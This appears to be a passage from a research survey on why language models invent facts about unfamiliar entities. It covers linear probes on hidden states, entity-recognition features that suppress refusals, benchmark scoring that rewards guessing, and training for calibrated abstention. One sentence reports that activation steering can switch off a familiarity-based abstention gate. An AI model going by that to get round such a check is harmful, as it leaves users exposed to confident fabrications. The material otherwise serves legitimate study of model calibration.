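Jung and Gonen's test with invented names comes closest to giving evidence about individual items. For each name, they calculated how often seven open models invented an answer across the four types of question. The models invented answers more often for names that looked more plausible. The rank correlation was 0.21 with the name's similarity to the real name it was based on, and 0.19 with the probability a language model assigned to the name. Both correlations were positive in all seven models.

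This suggests that models have a weak tendency to be fooled by the same names. If two models' responses each have a correlation of 0.2 with plausibility and are otherwise unrelated, their correlation with each other is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. Other features of a name could raise this correlation, but the researchers did not compare the models' responses directly.

Models could appear to agree more on a test that mixes invented and real items than they do on either kind alone. The same can happen when a test mixes easy and hard facts.

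To test this properly, researchers would first tell both models to guess, in order to find facts that both lack. They would then ask the same questions again with permission to abstain, and compare the abstentions with the chance baseline, separately for facts of similar rarity. They would also repeat each question, since a model may hedge in one reply and invent an answer in the next. Aijaz and colleagues already have much of the necessary data, because they counted how many of each model's eight replies to a question hedged. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.6-35B would be the best pair to start with, at least in Arabic, because the other three models hedge too rarely for a useful comparison.

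## Signals inside the model, and why they do not always reach the answer

Llama-3.1-8B hedged on only about 5% of English questions about Arabic Wikipedia facts it lacked. Either the model has no internal signal that separates the facts it knows from those it lacks, or it has one that barely affects what it writes. Researchers with a model's weights can test this by reading its internal activations. They have found a fairly strong signal, and how much it affects the answer seems to depend on later training.

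### Reading knowledge from hidden states

As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a hidden state for each token, which is a list of numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get one score. To train a probe to detect whether the model can answer a question correctly, researchers collect questions that the model reliably gets right and others that it reliably gets wrong. They record the hidden state for each question and choose the weights whose scores best separate the two groups, then test the probe on other questions.

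The usual measure of success is AUC (also called AUROC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen known fact scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one. Suppose three known facts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three unknown facts score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The known fact scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.89.

Aijaz and colleagues trained probes for three of their five models. For each model they used 5,000 questions, split evenly between Arabic and English and between known and unknown facts. They read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer, and trained a separate probe for every layer.

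| Model | Best layer | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 of 32 | 0.953 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 33 of 48 | 0.923 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 39 of 60 | 0.890 |

Page views alone gave an AUC of at most 0.60, and question length at most 0.58, so the probes were not just detecting famous subjects or short questions. When the researchers matched known and unknown questions by length, the AUC for Gemma-4-31B fell only to 0.831.

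The probes could still be detecting the type of question. If a model often guesses countries correctly but rarely guesses dates, a probe could do well by recognising questions about countries. The researchers tried a probe on layer 0, before the model combines any tokens, and got an AUC of about 0.5. This doesn't rule out the problem, because a chat prompt normally ends with the same marker whatever the question, so the layer 0 hidden state at that marker would contain nothing about the question. Comparing known and unknown facts of the same type, such as birthplaces, would be a better control.

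The test counted a fact as unknown if the model got it wrong in all eight attempts, and as known if the model got it right at least three-quarters of the time. It also left out the facts in between, which would be harder to classify, so the AUC for the whole question bank is probably lower. Aijaz and colleagues suggest that the AUC fell as the models got larger because a larger model's knowledge is harder to read with a linear probe. But the selection of facts may also explain the drop, because a larger model knows more obscure facts, and these may look more like the ones it lacks.

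Even so, the probes' results differ greatly from the models' answers. The probe for Gemma-4-12B had an AUC of 0.923, yet the model hedged on only 0.1% of its unknown facts in English.

### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the internal features behind this kind of signal. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a hidden state as the sum of a few directions from a very large set. Each direction is a feature, and many correspond to something people can recognise, such as a topic or a tone.

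The researchers asked two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest. They then looked for features that were active on many known entities and few unknown ones, or the reverse. The features that best separated the two groups did so for all four types of entity and were in the models' middle layers. One was active on the film "12 Angry Men" and the song "Yellow Submarine", and another on the made-up titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

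The researchers tested whether these features affect behaviour by adding them to the model's hidden states, a technique called steering. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the chat version of the smaller model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent facts about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

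Steering shows that the unknown-entity feature can cause refusals, but not how much it normally contributes, because the added signal was about twice the size of the hidden state. A second experiment gives better evidence of its normal contribution, since refusals fell sharply when the researchers changed the weights so that the model could no longer represent the feature.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, before any chat training, and the same features affected refusals in the chat model. This suggests that pretraining produces the signal and that chat training teaches the model to refuse in response to it. However, a model's answers may not always reflect the signal. When the researchers asked the smaller Gemma model whether it was sure it knew an entity, it favoured "yes" even for unknown ones, so asking a model directly is not a reliable way to read the signal.

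Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how recognition and refusal interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model refuses by default, because features that promote "I can't answer" are active for any question. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates known-entity features, which suppress the refusal. The unfamiliar name Michael Batkin does not activate them, so the model declines to say which sport Batkin plays. When the researchers switched on the known-answer features for Batkin, the model fairly consistently replied that he plays chess.

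This mechanism can misfire when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Some known-entity features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough led to a refusal. This is good evidence of what went wrong in that case, but not of how often such errors happen. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

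### Whether half-known entities are riskier

If a model refuses to answer by default and familiar names suppress that refusal, it could be more likely to make a confident error about an entity it half knows than about one it has never encountered. Such an error happens only when the name suppresses the refusal and the model lacks the fact. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Entity | Name suppresses the refusal | Fact is missing | Confident guesses |
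|---|---|---|---|
| Never mentioned | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| Half-known | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Famous | 100% | 10% | 10% |

A model that had learned Nuala Tierhan's name but not her birthplace would half-know her. In a model that almost never refuses, such as Gemma-4-12B, the middle row would not stand out, because confident guesses would be most common for the entities the model knows least about.

Some behavioural tests fit this account, including Fan and colleagues' comparison of invented items with real, little-known ones. *HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, asked about nonexistent places and suggests that a model can cope with rare locations because it recognises that it lacks knowledge, and with common ones because it knows enough to spot the invention. Models would then be most likely to hallucinate about moderately familiar locations. Jung and Gonen's finding that abstention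 on invented things correlates with abstention on rare ones does not rule this out.

None of these results shows that a suppressed refusal caused the errors, because the comparisons use the models' replies, not their activations. The studies that did read activations left out the most relevant cases. Ferrando and colleagues discarded partly known entities, and Aijaz and colleagues left out partly known facts. To test the explanation directly, researchers could take entities a model partly knows, ask it about the attributes it doesn't know, and check whether it refuses less often when the known-entity feature is stronger.

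Fame alone does not seem to cause the errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on questions about scientists, each with a right and a wrong candidate. Models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. For one GPT setting, the error rate was 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the others, and every other setting showed the same pattern. The paper instead attributes the errors to specific associations, such as one between a scientist and an award. The Karpathy error could be an example, since the paper involved came from a field strongly associated with him.

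Errors based on associations with the subject may also be harder for probes to detect. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject rather than whether its answer is true. In Llama 3 8B, these errors made up 14% of results for the most popular subjects. For the least popular, they made up 1%, and other wrong answers made up 94%. Probes may therefore work better for the rarest entities than for better-known ones.

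### Why a model may not use the signal

Ferrando and colleagues found entity-recognition features in both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, but the two models respond very differently when they lack knowledge. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about entities, each model described 38.8% of the entities correctly. Llama described 30.0% falsely, while Gemma, which abstained less, described 58.7% falsely. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found a wider split when it asked a panel of models about people's names. Some models often refused, while others always produced a confident-looking biography.

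Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have an incentive to train models to guess, because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, while abstaining scores 0. Guessing therefore raises the expected score even when *p* is 1/365, as it is for a random guess at a birthday.

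Suppose two models are tested on 100 questions. Each has learned the answers to 40 and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the other 60 correctly. One model guesses on all 60, and the other abstains on them.

| | Always guesses | Abstains when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected right answers | 46 | 40 |
| Expected wrong answers | 54 | 0 |
| Score with no penalty | 46 | 40 |
| Score with one point off per wrong answer | −8 | 40 |

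Without a penalty, the model that makes 54 false claims ranks first. With a penalty of *k* points for each wrong answer, a guess that has probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), so guessing raises the expected score only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for a penalty of three.

Kalai and colleagues think adding a few hallucination tests will not change this incentive while the main benchmarks still reward guessing. Their argument is plausible, but it does not measure how much guessing the incentive causes. Models that are tested on the same benchmarks differ a lot in how often they abstain, so the incentive can't be the whole explanation.

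Fine-tuning can also weaken the connection between the signal and the answer. If a training example gives Sligo as Tierhan's birthplace but the model has never learned this, the example trains it to answer confidently about an entity it doesn't recognise. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such examples in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*. According to Kalai and colleagues' summary, fine-tuning on new information can reduce hallucinations at first, but they later increase.

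One response is to fine-tune a model to answer only when it already knows the fact and to abstain otherwise. The training data then has to suit each model, because one model may be able to answer a question that another cannot. Aijaz and colleagues suggest using one model's list of unknown facts as a first draft of the next model's list, but they have not trained a model this way.

### Training a model to judge what it knows

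Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, measured how fine-tuning affects both a model's knowledge and its judgement of that knowledge. They asked Qwen2.5-7B whether it could answer each question correctly, and calculated its confidence as

P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

where P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities it gave to the two replies. They then fine-tuned it on 5,000 TriviaQA questions and tested it on 1,000 others. Accuracy rose from 68.0% to 87.4% on the training questions but fell from 67.2% to 54.6% on the others. On those other questions, the AUC of its confidence fell from 0.69 to 0.52, barely better than chance.

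Fu and colleagues propose a training method with three stages. First, the model writes responses, and training corrects only the wrong answers within them. Next, an added set of weights learns to predict whether the model can answer each question. These weights are trained on several snapshots of the model from the first stage, so their predictions have to change as the model learns. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards the model for answering when it can and for explaining what it lacks when it can't.

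The table converts their results on the other 1,000 questions into numbers of questions.

| | Original model | After all three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 672 | 692 |
| Wrong answers the model judged it could get right | 224 | 133 |
| Right answers the model judged it could not give | 82 | 127 |

The AUC rose to 0.81, and the model gave about 40% fewer wrong answers to questions it had predicted it could answer correctly. But it still made that prediction for 43% of the questions it got wrong, and it rejected 45 more questions that it would have answered correctly. Its scores on two general multiple-choice tests rose slightly. However, in a separate comparison of ways to add knowledge, a method similar to the first stage, correcting only the wrong part of an answer, reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems from 79.8% to 65.3%.

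An existing method, EliCal, gave the original model the same AUC of 0.81 without teaching it any new facts, although accuracy fell to 62.2%. The new method's main advantage is therefore that it keeps the model's judgement useful while its knowledge changes. Training aimed directly at confidence did not help two Llama 2 models in a simpler version of the experiment. They learned new answers, but their confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

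The trained model's confidence also depended on misleading cues. When related words preceded a question, average confidence was 0.67 and accuracy was 47.8%, compared with 0.18 and 42.4% for unrelated words. False sentences about the topic raised confidence from 0.60 to 0.77, while accuracy fell slightly.

Fu and colleagues also examined 1,149 questions that the model got wrong in all 16 attempts. Average confidence was 0.41 on the questions where its answers varied most and 0.81 on those where it nearly always gave the same answer. If this carries over to rare entities, a model will be most confident about predictable guesses, such as Dublin for an Irish architect. Two models are also most likely to share wrong answers of this kind. TriviaQA mostly covers well-documented subjects, so it is unclear how much the training would help with rare entities.

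### A gate that needs the answer key

Aijaz and colleagues simulated a gate that decides whether a model should answer. In Arabic, Gemma-4-12B without the gate gave right answers 8.5% of the time and confident wrong answers 90.3% of the time. With the gate, confident wrong answers fell to 1.6% and right answers fell only to 6.9%, while the system abstained on the other 91.5%.

These figures depend on knowing the right answers. The gate samples one answer, grades it against the answer key, and lets the model answer again only if the first answer was correct. If *n* of a model's *k* sampled answers are correct, the chance that the gate opens and the second answer is also correct is

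(*n*/*k*) × (*n* − 1)/(*k* − 1)

The gate opens only when the first answer is right, which happens for 8.5% of questions, so confident errors can't exceed 8.5%. The second answer is usually right too, so confident errors fall to 1.6% of questions. But the gate relies on an answer key, which a user asking about Tierhan doesn't have. The simulation shows that Gemma-4-12B can usually repeat a right answer, but not that a working system could achieve the same reduction.

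The same problem affects the claim that a single sampled answer identifies unknown facts with 91 to 97% precision, because the researchers need an answer key to grade that answer. This is acceptable for building training data, where they have the key. A linear probe is more practical for new questions, since it needs the key only during training.

The probe's AUC of 0.923 allows a rough estimate of what a real gate could do. Of 1,000 Arabic questions, 65 would involve facts known to Gemma-4-12B and 880 would involve unknown ones. The estimate ignores the partly known remainder and assumes that the probe's scores for known and unknown facts form two bell curves of equal width. A threshold that lets through 90% of the known facts (about 58) would also let through about 200 unknown ones. A stricter threshold that lets through half of the known facts (about 32) would let through about 19 unknown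 ones. Confident errors could therefore fall to about 2% of questions, close to the simulated result, but the gate would also block half the known facts. The partly known facts would make the real results worse.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that gating on familiarity makes a model abstain more on long-tail entities. Users asking about obscure people would therefore get fewer answers than other users, and the model would withhold some answers it could have given correctly. The same paper reports that steering can suppress abstention as easily as induce it, so anyone able to change a model's activations could disable the gate.

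### Whether the signal transfers between models

A probe trained on one model can't be used directly on another. Hidden states often differ in length, and even when they don't, there is no reason to expect the same position to mean the same thing in two separately trained models. Aijaz and colleagues therefore trained a new probe for each model. They tested transfer between models using lists of unknown facts, so their results show that the gaps overlap but not that the internal signals match.

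The signal seems to occur at similar depths across models. The best probes were between half and just over two-thirds of the way through each of the three models, and Ferrando and colleagues found their clearest features in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama models. This similarity could make the signal easier to find in a new model, but researchers would still need facts they know the model has or lacks.

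Related models are a partial exception, since features from Gemma 2's base version still worked in its chat version. But a readout can become less accurate even within one model. Fu and colleagues taught a model new facts in three rounds without updating the confidence weights after the first. With those weights, the AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.75. Among the questions the model answered wrongly, the share it predicted it could answer correctly rose from 46% to 75%. Retraining the weights after each round kept the AUC at about 0.80.

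Researchers could better test whether two models internally register the same gaps by asking both the same questions, reading each model's hidden states with its own probe, and comparing the probe scores on facts that both models lack. A strong correlation among questions of the same type would suggest that both models represent the same entities as unfamiliar, even if only one of them abstains. Outsiders could run this test on open-weight models, but only the developers of closed models can read those models' hidden states.
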